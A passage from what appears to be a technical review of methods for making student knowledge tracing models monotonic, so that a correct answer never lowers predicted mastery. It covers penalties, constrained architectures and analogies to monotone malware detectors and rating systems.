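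Some recent models have a monotonicity term, but it constrains how the prediction depends on estimated mastery, not how that estimate responds to an answer. *DIKT* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates a student's mastery of each skill as a number from 0 to 1 and uses it to predict success on the next question. Its penalty applies when a higher mastery estimate would lower the predicted chance of success. If a right answer lowers the mastery estimate, the prediction falls too, and the penalty is zero because the two moved together. Another term pushes the predicted chance of success towards 0 when mastery is 0, which doesn't allow for lucky guesses.

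*CodeGENCAT* (2026), a system for adaptive programming tests, averages a student's estimated mastery of the skills in a question and trains this average to match whether the student's code was right. This too ties mastery to success but does not constrain the effect of adding an answer to the student's record.

### Where to apply the penalty

A sampled penalty acts directly only on the pairs drawn during training, which leaves gaps even for a simple curve. *GC-ART* (2026) describes a network that learns how to adjust the brightness of images, with a penalty wherever its brightness curve decreases from one point to the next on a 32-point grid. The paper notes that this discourages decreases on the grid but doesn't guarantee that the whole curve is monotonic. The curve can still dip between two grid points without being penalised. There is far more room for such dips across student histories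 than on a single curve.

The points at which the penalty is applied determine where the network is monotonic. Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Not Too Close and Not Too Far* (2021), compared three choices of points for networks with a fixed list of numerical inputs. One earlier method used random points from the whole range of possible inputs, and another used the training examples. Monteiro and colleagues proposed drawing pairs from a pool of both and picking a random point on the line between the two members of each pair.

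When there are many inputs, random points work badly because nearly all of them lie far from the data. In a ball with 50 dimensions, for instance, 99.5% of the volume is in the outermost tenth of the radius. The researchers tested all three methods on artificial data in which a fifth of the inputs should have had a monotonic effect. They counted a violation at any point where a slight increase in one of those inputs would lower the output. The table gives the percentage of points with a violation.

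| Penalty applied at | Random points, 100 inputs | Test data, 100 inputs | Random points, 500 inputs | Test data, 500 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No points | 99.90 | 99.99 | 93.98 | 90.01 |
| Random points | 0.00 | 3.49 | 0.02 | 19.90 |
| Training data | 1.30 | 0.36 | 9.25 | 5.57 |
| Mixtures | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

With 500 inputs, the network penalised at random points almost never violated monotonicity at random points, but it did so on a fifth of the test data. Penalising at mixtures kept violations below 0.5% on both, and none of the penalties changed prediction error much. *Monotonicity Regularization* (2022), a longer paper on the method, extends such penalties to other uses, including making classifiers more robust.

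These networks take numbers as inputs, and a student's history can't be averaged with a random one in the same way. But the result suggests that Lee and colleagues' edits may be poorly placed. Each pair starts from a real history, but the edited version may contain dozens of inserted right answers to questions from all over the course, in an order no tutor would choose. The case that matters most to a tutor, one extra success on the skill the student is practising, hardly ever occurs in this sample. The Challenge data have 102 skills, so if the questions were spread evenly among them, only about one inserted answer in a hundred would be on the same skill as a given later question.

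Nearly all of the penalty therefore applies across skills, where an accurate prediction is most likely to decrease. The penalty also tends to push predictions for unrelated skills upward. Suppose a success in geometry tells us nothing about fractions, and the network's predictions for two fractions questions move by +0.02 and −0.02 because of noise. The average effect is zero, as it should be. The penalty doesn't affect the rise but removes the fall, so the average becomes +0.01. With many inserted answers, a network could learn to raise its predictions for every skill after a success on any skill. General ability partly justifies this, but the penalty would push in the same direction even if it didn't.

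A developer could change the sampling without changing the loss. Most edits could add one or two answers on the same skill as a later question, using questions the tutor might have set at that point. The sample could also include flips and a smaller share of large random edits. The random edits would cover less familiar histories, much as mixtures cover the space between the data and random points. The developer could lower the penalty's weight, or drop the penalty, for pairs on unrelated skills.

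Even with better sampling, a penalty would not guarantee monotonicity. Monteiro and colleagues note that a network trained this way needs separate verification, which can take a lot of computation, and may need several rounds of retraining. Pan and Tezuka's pre-training on artificial histories gives no guarantee either. In 1997, Sill wrote that the earlier penalty used on credit card applicant data enforced monotonicity only approximately. Certainty requires a model whose structure rules out violations. Abu-Mostafa had already advised in 1992 that a property should be built into the model where feasible, to get its full benefit.

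## Other ways to train the ordering in

Lee and colleagues' penalty compares a student's whole history with an edited copy, and Pan and Tezuka's pre-training uses invented histories. Other methods change what a network learns from the real record alone, or from a single flipped answer. Some add targets for predictions that the ordinary loss never scores, and others limit how far predictions move from one answer to the next. These methods target different properties, although papers often present them as fixes for the same fault. A network can have any of these properties and still break the ordering.

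### Scoring the skill just answered

After a student answers a question on decimals, DKT updates its predictions for every skill, but its loss scores only the prediction for the next question. If that question is on fractions, this training step doesn't tie the new prediction for decimals to the answer the student just gave. As a result, the estimate for a skill can fall right after a correct answer on it, or rise right after a mistake. Yeung and Yeung called this the reconstruction problem.

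Their modified network, DKT+, has a reconstruction term in its loss. Let yₜ(q) be the predicted chance of success on skill q after t answers, and let ℓ be the usual cross-entropy loss for one answer. The ordinary loss L is the average of ℓ(yₜ(qₜ₊₁), rₜ₊₁). The reconstruction term R is the average of

ℓ(yₜ(qₜ), rₜ),

which scores the network on an answer it has already read. R is smallest when the prediction is 1 after every right answer and 0 after every wrong one, so it targets the level of the prediction and not the direction of the change. If a success lowers a prediction from 0.95 to 0.90, the step adds 0.11 to the sum behind R. If a success raises a prediction from 0.50 to 0.70, the step adds 0.36, although only the first step is a violation.

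R also biases the predicted probabilities. Suppose students who have just succeeded on a skill get the next question on it right 80% of the time, and R has a weight of 0.1. If the next question is on the same skill 90% of the time, a network free to choose this prediction would minimise its loss at (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82. If the next question is on the same skill only 10% of the time, the minimum is at (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1)/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.90. A tutor that moves students on when the prediction reaches 0.85 would then do so too early, but only on skills that it mixes with others.

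DKT+ also has two waviness terms. In one student's record, DKT's predictions for most skills rose and fell together, including those for skills the student was not practising at the time. To discourage this, W₁ is the average absolute change in the predictions between consecutive steps, taken over all skills, and W₂² is the average squared change. The full loss is

L + λᵣR + λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂².

Yeung and Yeung measured direction by comparing the predictions for the skill just answered immediately before and after the answer. They scored each change +1 if it went in the right direction and −1 if it went in the wrong one. If the average score is m₁ and no prediction stays exactly the same, the share of wrong-way changes is (1 − m₁)/2. This share resembles the inconsistency rate, except that no other answers come between the two predictions. The table gives this share, W₁ and the ordinary AUC, each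 for DKT and then DKT+, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Wrong-way changes (%) | Average change, all skills | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 35.0 / 27.6 | 0.083 / 0.023 | 0.8212 / 0.8227 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 19.0 / 9.4 | 0.028 / 0.012 | 0.7365 / 0.7371 |
| ASSISTments Challenge | 44.2 / 34.7 | 0.069 / 0.015 | 0.7343 / 0.7285 |
| Statics2011 | 63.0 / 26.2 | 0.136 / 0.007 | 0.8159 / 0.8349 |
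| Simulated-5 | 57.6 / 4.7 | 0.043 / 0.020 | 0.8255 / 0.8264 |

The two largest improvements, on Statics2011 and Simulated-5, are the least useful because they correct predictions about questions the student won't see again. Labels don't repeat in these datasets, so R is the only term that scores predictions for labels the student has already answered, and the network can satisfy it by copying the last answer. On the three ASSISTments datasets, where labels do repeat, the share of wrong-way changes fell by 7 to 10 percentage points with almost no loss in AUC. On the Challenge data, however, more than a third of the changes still went the wrong way.

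Yeung and Yeung chose the weights partly for their effect on m₁, whereas Lee and colleagues tuned their penalties only for AUC. This may be one reason DKT+ has a measured effect on direction and a smaller gain in AUC.

### Why smoothness is not monotonicity

The waviness terms penalize a rise as much as a fall of the same size. Suppose a student gives five right answers in a row on a skill, and the prediction for that skill falls by 0.01 after each, from 0.60 to 0.55. The predictions are very smooth, but every change is a violation. W₁ would penalize the justified rise of 0.235 in the first Bayesian Knowledge Tracing example over 20 times as much as one of these falls.

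Smoothing may still improve direction indirectly, by suppressing noise. When Yeung and Yeung increased the waviness weights on the 2009 ASSISTments data, holding the weight on R fixed, m₁ tended to rise, but the average movement in the right direction shrank. They concede that it is hard to say how low waviness should be, because the right amount of movement depends on how the skills in a course are related.

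Shukurlu's later survey presents DKT+ as a smoothness penalty and leaves out the reconstruction term, the only part of the loss that depends on whether the latest answer was right. In Yeung and Yeung's own experiment, DKT+ raised AUC from 0.8212 to 0.8227, a gain of 0.0015 over DKT on the same data. The survey lists the 0.8227 beside an AUC of 0.740 for DKT, which makes the improvement look much larger.

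UNVaMP, the 2026 model by Cook and colleagues, raises the same question because its loss controls how a student's estimated knowledge changes. The model represents that knowledge as a set of bell curves, each with a mean and a variance. Its loss adds β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the new curves and the previous ones. If the variance σ² stays the same, the divergence for one curve is

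(change in mean)²/(2σ²),

so a rise and an equal fall cost the same. The penalty limits the size of updates and does not constrain their direction.

One version of UNVaMP makes the predicted chance of success rise with estimated proficiency in the question's skills. But like DIKT, the model by Wu and colleagues, it doesn't guarantee that a right answer raises the proficiency estimate.

Cook and colleagues measured how smoothing affects prediction. On ASSISTments data, β = 0.001 cut the average movement of the proficiency estimates from 0.418 to 0.039, while AUC went from 0.736 to 0.738. Raising β to 0.1 cut the movement to 0.007 and AUC to 0.703. On a small dataset of statistics exercises, going from no smoothing to β = 0.1 lowered AUC from 0.815 to 0.713. Light smoothing therefore seems to remove mostly noise, while heavy smoothing stops the model from responding to evidence. The researchers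 did not measure how often a right answer lowered an estimate, and they acknowledge that no interpretable rules govern the updates.

### Targets for skills the student was not asked about

The gap in DKT's loss is wider when each problem has several steps. In one fractions tutor, adding fractions with different denominators takes eight steps, and each step counts as a separate skill, so the next answer is almost always on a different skill from the last. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Modifying Deep Knowledge Tracing for Multi-step Problems* (2022), trained DKT at every step to predict the student's next answer on nearly every skill, however far ahead that answer comes.

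Suppose a student converts a numerator correctly at step 1, incorrectly at step 9 and correctly at step 17. The target for that skill is a wrong answer from just after step 1 until step 9, then a right answer until step 17. Only predictions made after the student's last answer on a skill have no target.

These targets are better founded than the reconstruction term's because they come from the student's later answers. The loss rewards a rise in the prediction after a success only if students who succeed tend to do better the next time they meet the skill, so a network could still learn a justified exception to monotonicity. The loss also encourages steady predictions, since a skill's target stays the same between two answers on that skill.

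One drawback is that the loss counts some answers far more than others. Each answer supplies one target for every step since the previous answer on the same skill, so a gap of eight steps gives eight targets and a gap of 100 gives 100. Yeung and Yeung had proposed a related loss that scores each prediction against all the student's later answers and gives less weight to those further ahead. That would reduce the imbalance, but neither team tested it.

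The evidence for the 2022 loss is a pair of heat maps for one student. Ordinary DKT's predictions for three of the skills were at first high enough to indicate mastery, then swung repeatedly between high and low while the student kept answering correctly. With the new loss, the predictions stayed high. Zhang and colleagues report neither an AUC nor a violation rate. They note a fault in both networks. While the student was still adding fractions with the same denominator, predictions rose for multiplication and for different denominators, which the student had not yet tried. Some transfer between these skills is plausible, but a network that raised every prediction after any success would produce the same pattern.

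### Flipping only the latest answer

*Counterfactual Monotonic Knowledge Tracing for Assessing Students' Dynamic Mastery of Knowledge Concepts* introduces CMKT, a model that is trained on the ordering more directly. After each answer, training updates the student's state twice from the same starting point, once with the actual answer and once with the opposite one. Each updated state gives a mastery estimate for every skill in the question. Mastery here means the predicted chance of success on a hypothetical question of the highest difficulty. The estimate after a right answer should be at least as high as the estimate after a wrong one. This comparison is a flip test on the latest answer, an edit that Lee and colleagues' penalties leave out, and it needs only one extra update per step.

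Let d be the mastery estimate with the right answer minus the estimate with the wrong one. Each skill in the question adds

(1/μ) · max(0, 1 − d)²

to the loss, with μ = 0.25. Both estimates lie between 0 and 1, so d can't exceed 1, and the penalty shrinks as d grows but reaches zero only at that extreme. In one real student's record, a first right answer on adding and subtracting decimals gave a mastery estimate of 0.70, and a wrong answer would have given 0.51. The pair is already in the right order, but it still adds about 2.6 to the loss, compared with 4 if the estimates had been equal. The penalty thus trains the network to react strongly to the latest answer, and only the rest of the loss holds it back. A penalty of max(0, −d) would stop as soon as the order was right.

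The comparison works for individual skills because it stays within one student's record. For a single student, success on a question that needs skills A and B is evidence for both, and failure is evidence against both, even if we can't tell which one is missing. The covariance formula from the discussion of explaining away confirms this. The covariance between having A and having both skills is

P(A and B) × (1 − P(A)),

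which is never negative, whatever the earlier record implies about the student. Slips and guesses reduce it without changing its sign, as long as s + g stays below 1. As earlier examples showed, the assumption can fail on compensatory questions or when students learn more from mistakes than from successes.

Even if every such pair were in the right order, three kinds of violation could remain:

- A mastery estimate could fall from 0.80 to 0.75 after a success, as long as a failure would have lowered it further.
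- A later update could reverse the order, because the penalty covers only the moment just after the answer.
- A flip could change the estimates for skills outside the question, which also enter the predictions for later questions.

The researchers tested CMKT on three ASSISTments releases, a sample of EdNet, and records of 567 algebra students. Its AUC ranged from 0.742 to 0.826, and it beat the best of eight other models on every dataset, by 0.003 to 0.008. The researchers also added the penalty to five existing networks, which is a better test of the penalty because CMKT differs from the other models in many ways. AUC rose in all 25 combinations of network and dataset, by 0.001 to 0.009.

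They also introduced a score for the mastery estimates. For each question, it measures, as an AUC, how well students' estimated mastery of the skill separates those who got the question right from those who got it wrong. They could compute it only on the two datasets with one skill per question, where CMKT scored 0.695 and 0.713, compared with 0.629 and 0.638 for the best of the other models. Adding the penalty to the five existing networks raised their scores by only 0.016 on average. Some of CMKT's lead therefore comes from elsewhere in its design, probably from its simple output formula, since replacing that formula with a deep network lowered the mastery score considerably, though it improved the predictions.

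This score compares different students, so it doesn't count violations. The study doesn't report what share of flips put the two mastery estimates in the wrong order, with and without the penalty, although the same training code could have calculated it. As published, the output formula also keeps every predicted chance of success between about 0.27 and 0.73, so a tutor could not use a threshold of 0.80.

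### Rules with learned weights

Responsible-DKT, the main model in *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, adds explicit rules to a recurrent network. Two right answers in a row on a skill or quiz activate a "mastered" rule, and three wrong answers activate a "not mastered" rule. An active rule adds a term to the sum that the model turns into a probability. The model also averages its internal representations of the student's past answers on the same skill or quiz and adds a term based on that average.

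Training sets the weight of each rule. If the weights have the expected signs, the two mastery rules taken alone respect the ordering, because no favourable edit can switch off "mastered" or switch on "not mastered". But nothing guarantees those signs, and the rest of the network can outweigh the rules. Suppose a second right answer activates a rule that adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while the recurrent part's contribution falls by 0.6. The prediction drops from 0.60 to 0.55. Setting the weights by hand, which the researchers mention as an option, would not prevent such a drop.

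The data came from 167 Estonian sixth-graders who used an online mathematics platform in September 2021. After the researchers removed students with too few answers, 105 were left for training, 15 for validation and 30 for testing. The platform recorded scores, and the researchers counted those below 37, the cut-off for the lowest quarter, as wrong answers and the rest as right. The "mastered" rule therefore only requires a student to score outside the bottom quarter twice, which is a weaker standard than the word normally means.

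The two baselines were the same neural-symbolic model without the rules and an ordinary DKT network. Each cell gives results for histories of up to 10, 50, 100 and 475 answers, in that order, with all the training data.

| Model | AUC | Inconsistency rate | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible-DKT | 0.86 / 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.41 / 0.40 / 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.18 / 0.17 / 0.17 / 0.17 |
| Without rules | 0.78 / 0.73 / 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.48 / 0.46 / 0.43 / 0.44 | 0.12 / 0.09 / 0.11 / 0.11 |
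| DKT | 0.75 / 0.76 / 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.45 / 0.46 / 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.14 / 0.13 |

Responsible-DKT's inconsistency was four to eight percentage points lower than DKT's and the lowest of the three models, but more than a third of its changes still went the wrong way. It was also the most volatile of the three.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the mastery rules. The researchers class the average of past answers as a symbolic rule, so the baseline without rules appears to lack it too. In the trained model, this average had the strongest activation and appeared most often. With 10% of the training data, or about ten students, Responsible-DKT reached an AUC of 0.88 on the longest histories, which suggests that a simple summary of past results may account for much of its performance. Like the averages in attention networks, this one can break the ordering. Testing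 a version with the average but without the mastery rules would help separate the two effects.

The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 30 test students and the researchers reported no variation between runs or splits. In a plot of one student's record, DKT's prediction rises through a series of mistakes, while Responsible-DKT's changes as expected after each answer. But the researchers fixed the weights for that plot and let the rules respond to a single answer, so it does not show how the tested model behaves.

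### Comparing the methods

Nobody appears to have run the 2021 edit tests on any of these models. The effects below come from different data and different measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A developer could combine several of the methods, for example by adding next-answer targets to a flip penalty that stops applying once the order is right.

| Method | Property targeted | Measured effect on violations | Effect on AUC | Guarantee |
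|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT+ | High prediction after a success and low after a mistake, on the skill just answered; small changes overall | Wrong-way changes down 7 to 10 points on ASSISTments data, and more where labels never repeat | −0.006 to +0.019 | None |
| Next-answer targets (2022) | Accurate predictions for skills not asked about at that step | No rate reported; steadier predictions for one student | Not reported | None |
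| CMKT penalty | Higher mastery after a right answer than after a wrong answer to the same question | No rate reported; mastery estimates separate students better | +0.001 to +0.009 in five existing networks | None |
| Responsible-DKT | Higher prediction after two successes in a row, lower after three mistakes | Inconsistency rate of 0.36, against 0.44 for both baselines, on the longest histories | 0.89, against 0.78 without rules and 0.80 for DKT | None, because training sets the weights |
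| UNVaMP | Small changes in estimated knowledge, in either direction | No rate reported | −0.012 to +0.002 with light smoothing; −0.102 to −0.011 with heavy smoothing | None |

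## Models built so that a correct answer cannot lower the prediction

A model can guarantee the ordering if a correct answer can affect the prediction only by raising it. The simplest model that comes close to this is older than DKT.

### Counting successes and failures

Pavlik, Cen and Koedinger (2009), in *Performance factors analysis*, adapted an existing statistical model so that a tutor could also use it to choose practice. Performance Factors Analysis (PFA) counts a student's past successes sⱼ and failures fⱼ on each skill j. For a new question, it adds up a score over the skills the question needs,

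m = Σⱼ (βⱼ + γⱼsⱼ + ρⱼfⱼ),

and predicts success with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Here βⱼ reflects how easy the skill is, and γⱼ and ρⱼ are the weights on successes and failures.

Inserting a right answer adds γⱼ to m for each skill its question shares with the predicted question and changes nothing else, so it cannot lower the prediction if no γⱼ is negative. Similarly, deleting a wrong answer cannot lower the prediction if no ρⱼ is positive, and changing a wrong answer to a right one cannot lower it if γⱼ is at least ρⱼ for every skill.

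Ordinary fitting does not enforce these signs. In *Challenges to Applying Performance Factor Analysis to Existing Learning Systems*, Maier, Baker and Stalzer (2021) fitted PFA to data from a sixth-grade mathematics course with 64 skills. Six skills, all rare in the data, received negative success weights. Restricting γ to between 0 and 1 and ρ to between −1 and 0 enforced the signs and raised AUC slightly, from 0.7818 to 0.7834.

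Maier and colleagues consider a positive ρ acceptable as long as γ is larger, because students can learn from mistakes. A developer who agrees could require only γ ≥ 0 and γ ≥ ρ. The model would then preserve the ordering for insertions and flips but not for deletions, where a drop in the prediction is often accurate.

A negative γ may also correctly reflect the order of questions in a course. If a tutor moves students from easy to hard questions within one skill, successes lead to harder questions, and a model that does not distinguish between questions within the skill will attribute the later failures to the earlier successes. Giving each question its own β should remove much of this effect.

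The guarantee also depends on adding the terms. Maier and colleagues tried multiplying them instead, to represent questions that require every skill at once. If the terms for two skills are −1 and 0.5, a correct answer that raises the second term to 0.7 lowers m from −0.5 to −0.7, and the prediction falls from 0.38 to 0.33. The multiplied version was also much less accurate, with an AUC of 0.67.

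PFA is simple, but it discards most of the history. Given the same number of right and wrong answers, it makes the same prediction whether the student's last answer was right or wrong, and whether the successes came yesterday or last year. A success on integers has no effect on its prediction for fractions.

### A recurrent network that keeps the order

A recurrent network can use the order of the answers and still ensure that changing a wrong answer to a correct one never lowers the prediction. One design starts from the simple form of DKT, with state hₜ = φ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b) and prediction σ(V hₜ + c). It requires every entry of W, U and V to be zero or positive, and φ to be an increasing function such as tanh.

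The input code also has to change. DKT uses separate entries for right and wrong answers to a question, so changing a wrong answer to a right one raises one entry and lowers another. With a single entry per question, set to +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the same change only raises the input.

Changing answer k from wrong to right leaves the states before step k the same. It raises one input at step k, so no entry of the state can fall at that step. At each later step t, both histories receive the same answer, U has no negative entries, and φ is increasing, so if no entry of the state is lower after step t − 1, none is lower after step t. By induction, no entry of the final state is lower. Since V has no negative entries either, the prediction cannot fall.

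An insertion adds a step, so the argument also requires that a correct answer never lower any entry of the state, whatever the previous state was. For deletions, it requires that an incorrect answer never raise any entry.

Non-negative weights do not ensure that inserting a correct answer never lowers the prediction. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, the recurrent weight U is 0.5, and a correct answer adds 1.0 inside the tanh for a hard question and 0.3 for an easy one. A correct answer to the hard question raises the state to 0.76. Inserting a correct answer to the easy question after it lowers the state to 0.59. A wrong answer to the easy question, which subtracts 0.3 inside the tanh, would have lowered the state to 0.08. The network still passes the flip test because changing that answer from wrong to correct raises the state.

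The state falls because the network forgets a little at every step. A model can avoid this by measuring forgetting with a clock. For example, it could predict

σ(β + Σᵢ wᵢ e^(−κ(T − tᵢ))),

where T is the time of the prediction, tᵢ is the time of past answer i, and κ ≥ 0 is the rate of forgetting. The weight wᵢ depends on the two questions, and is never negative for a right answer or positive for a wrong one. An inserted success then adds a term that cannot be negative and leaves the other terms alone. This model respects all three kinds of edit and allows for both forgetting and transfer between skills. It cannot represent interactions between answers, such as one success explaining away another.

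No published study appears to have trained a constrained recurrent network on student histories. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) tests one on simulated credit histories, where a risk score must never fall if the borrower's exposure rises at any step. The network's state has two parts, a sum that decays at each step and a running maximum.

The constrained network had no violations on 128,724 pairs of histories. Unconstrained models violated the ordering on 38.5% to 40.4% of pairs, and networks trained with a penalty violated it on 34.5% to 35.6%. Some of the pairs came from a deliberate search for violations. The constrained network's AUC was at most 0.0004 below that of the better of two unconstrained sequence networks.

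That is a favourable setting. Tan generated the outcomes from monotone rules, so there were no real exceptions to monotonicity for the constraint to rule out. The tests also raised existing inputs but never inserted new ones, and a sum that decays at each step would fail some insertion tests.

Two other results give a better idea of how much accuracy such models might lose. A more generic monotone recurrent network trailed the unconstrained LSTM by up to 0.021. A monotone model that saw only totals, extremes and the last value trailed the constrained recurrent network by up to 0.044. That gap was widest when the influence of past exposures faded gradually, and it nearly closed when the latest exposure dominated. PFA, which uses only totals, could lose accuracy in the same way.

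### Gates and attention

Non-negative weights are not enough to make an LSTM monotone, because its gates multiply quantities that may be negative. Suppose earlier wrong answers have left a memory entry at −2, and changing the current answer from wrong to right raises the forget gate from 0.5 to 0.9. The retained value then falls from −1.0 to −1.8, even though the answer improved.

If the memory and the new information are kept at or above zero, this problem no longer occurs for flips. Tan notes that a patented gated network for credit scoring restricts its activations this way, which rules out tanh. An inserted success can still shrink the memory because the forget gate is below 1.

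Softmax attention has a different obstacle because its weights must add up to 1. Raising the weight on one answer therefore lowers the weight on the others, whatever the signs in the weight matrices. This shift in weight is why an easy success lowered a strong record's average in the earlier example. Leaving out the normalisation and fixing the signs of the values turns attention into a plain sum, much like the clock-based model.

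*Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* reports that selectively enforcing monotonicity in Transformer language models improves their robustness. Constraining some layers does not by itself make the final output monotonic, nor does it determine how the output changes when an event is inserted into the sequence.

### Lattices, solvers and what has reached sequences

Most monotone networks take a fixed list of numbers as input. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) cites the classical result that networks with non-negative weights can approximate any monotone function, but this result depends on the activations. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains that such networks can produce only convex functions if they use common convex activations. If the input were a count of successes, each extra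 success would have to raise the score by at least as much as the one before, so the model could not learn diminishing returns. Using tanh or a mixture of activations avoids this limitation.

A lattice network stores outputs in a table and interpolates between them. With two inputs, the table might hold 0.2 when both are low, 0.5 or 0.4 when only one is high, and 0.8 when both are high. Training keeps each entry at least as large as the neighbouring entries with lower inputs, which makes the interpolated function monotone. But the table doubles in size with each added input, so a long history must first be condensed into a short summary. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) instead uses a network that takes maxima of weighted sums with non-negative weights, passes each maximum through an increasing function, and outputs the smallest result.

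Another approach is to train an ordinary network and then try to prove that it is monotone. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) turns the search for a violation into an optimisation problem. Networks with ReLU activations are piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer solver can either find a violating pair of inputs or prove that none exists. According to Tan's summary, Sivaraman and colleagues (2020) alternate between training the network and using a logic solver to find violations, which they then repair.

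*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) points out that such solvers scale poorly with the number of units. A recurrent network repeats its units at every step, so a history of 200 answers would make the problem very large. An LSTM's gates and smooth activations would also require approximations.

| Approach | Source of the guarantee | Use on sequences |
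|---|---|---|
| PFA with fixed signs | Signs of the weights on counts | Student answers, reduced to counts |
| Constrained recurrent network | Non-negative weights, increasing activations | Simulated credit histories |
| Maximum over events, then a monotone classifier | A new event cannot lower a maximum | Program logs |
| Lattice network | Ordered table entries | Summaries of credit histories and program logs |
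| Solver-based certification | Proof for one trained network | Apparently none |
| Training on counterexamples | Repeated search and repair | Apparently none |

### Two misleading names

Some knowledge tracing models are described in terms that wrongly suggest this guarantee. AKT, an attention network from 2020, uses "monotonic attention", which means that the weight on a past answer decays with time. This rule does not make a right answer count for more than a wrong one.

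LPKT is not a monotone model, though it is easy to mistake for one. In *Learning Process-consistent Knowledge Tracing*, Shen, Liu and colleagues give every answer, right or wrong, a positive "learning gain". The model adds this gain to the part of the old knowledge state that a forgetting gate keeps, so a right answer can still lower the state. Suppose an entry of the state is 0.8 and the gate keeps 70% of it, or 0.56. A right answer with a gain of 0.1 lowers the entry to 0.66, while a wrong answer with a gain of 0.3 raises it to 0.86.

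Shen and colleagues designed LPKT this way because they consider it unreasonable for DKT to lower its estimate of a student's knowledge after a mistake, given that students learn from mistakes. This overlooks that a mistake is also evidence of how much the student knows, which may be less than the model had estimated even after the student learns from it.

### Where people look for violations

A guarantee is most valuable when someone can profit from a violation, as when a player in a competitive game can benefit from losing on purpose. The rating system Glicko-2 tracks each player's volatility, which rises when results are erratic and makes later rating changes larger. Ebtekar and Liu (2021), in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, explain that a player can therefore lose deliberately to raise their volatility, then win back more rating points than they lost. Players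 exploited this in Pokémon Go, and a similar flaw affected TopCoder's programming contests. Volatility can violate monotonicity for much the same reason as an LSTM's gates, because one result changes how much other results count.

Ebtekar and Liu's alternative, Elo-MMR, reduces the influence of old contests by an amount that does not depend on how the player did. Placing higher in a contest raises the player's performance score for it, and a higher score in any past contest raises the current rating. They prove by induction that a better past placing never lowers the current rating, if the contests entered and the other players' histories stay fixed. Elo-MMR matched or beat the accuracy of existing systems in their tests.

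The theorem covers the equivalent of a flip, but not an insertion. A highly rated player can still lose rating by entering an extra contest and doing only moderately well, so such a player may have a reason to skip contests even though the system removes the incentive to lose them.

A monotone malware detector guarantees that adding content to a program cannot lower its threat score. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer et al., 2018) describes one that detected 62% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. Its detection rate was about 13% lower than an ordinary classifier's. Harmless features are evidence that a program is safe, but a monotone detector cannot use that evidence.

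Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018), in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, applied the idea to logs of running programs, a case close to the insertion test for student histories. New log lines can only raise the score. On complete logs, their monotone models had AUCs of 0.987 to 0.994, compared with 0.999998 for the unconstrained model. The best monotone model misranked about 3,000 times as many pairs of programs as the unconstrained model.

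The comparison reversed when the detector classified programs as they ran, using the highest score so far. The unconstrained model's AUC fell to 0.51 on a sample of 1,000 logs because its score rose and fell as harmless programs ran. The monotone models' AUCs did not change. A lattice version was unstable during training and did significantly worse than the other monotone models.

Newer designs may lose less accuracy. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, use an unconstrained network to encode each feature separately, then take the maximum over all features and apply a monotone classifier to the result. They report state-of-the-art accuracy while keeping the guarantee. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows that any detector robust to such changes can be rewritten as a monotone detector if its features are suitably processed. The choice of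 features may therefore have caused some of the earlier loss of accuracy.

A knowledge tracing model could use the same division, with a flexible network scoring each answer and a monotone rule combining the scores. It would need to handle evidence in both directions, because a student's record contains mistakes as well as correct answers. Taking the maximum would ignore repeated correct answers with equal scores, so a sum might work better.

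### Advice from a model that breaks the ordering

Violations could also mislead students who ask how to improve. KTCF, the search method that Kim and colleagues published in January 2026, selects past mistakes and turns them into a study plan. For a student who struggled to identify leap years, the plan included calendar cycles, counting multiples and remainders after division.

KTCF changes only wrong answers. Two older search methods lacked this restriction, and on average 62% and 50% of their changes turned right answers into wrong ones. A student who took those changes literally as advice would have to unlearn things.

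Raising a monotone model's prediction never requires changing a correct answer to a wrong one. Undoing such a change cannot lower the prediction, so the remaining changes still work. DKT might require such changes, but the percentages don't show how often, because both older methods started from random answers and may have kept some of them. Kim and colleagues could find out by undoing each of these changes in turn and rerunning DKT.

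KTCF's restriction keeps absurd advice out of the plan but doesn't correct the model. If fixing a mistake on remainders would lower DKT's prediction for leap years, the search may leave remainders out of the plan, even if the student needs to practise them.

Students can't change their old answers. They can only answer new questions, which is an insertion. Suppose a model guarantees only that a flip, changing an old answer from wrong to right, won't lower its prediction. It might recommend practice on remainders and then lower its prediction for leap years after the student answers the remainder questions correctly. Even a guarantee that also covered insertions would not show that the practice works, because the model learned from records of what students did and not from an experiment.

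### What a hard constraint rules out

A hard constraint rules out accurate exceptions along with mistakes, which can make a model much less accurate. In the earlier example of a teacher who gives a review question mostly to weak students, the accurate prediction for the test question is 0.83 without the review question and 0.55 after a right answer to it. A model that respects insertions cannot predict a lower value after the right answer than without the review question. Its squared error is lowest when it predicts about 0.72 for both groups. This reduces its AUC from 0.67 to 0.54, and it overestimates the students who most need help.

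Guaranteeing the ordering only for flips would not reduce accuracy in this example, because the accurate prediction is still higher after a right answer to the review question than after a wrong answer. The model could use the list of questions without restriction and apply the constraint only to the results. Partially monotone networks, such as those that *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* describes, already let a developer choose which inputs must have an increasing effect.

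In some cases, the prediction should also fall when an answer flips from incorrect to correct, for instance when a question involves several skills. A developer could allow these drops but limit their size. Fingerhut and colleagues build a network as one monotone network minus another, which can represent functions that are not monotone. They use this design to bound a network's outputs with little computation, and it was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network in most of their tests.

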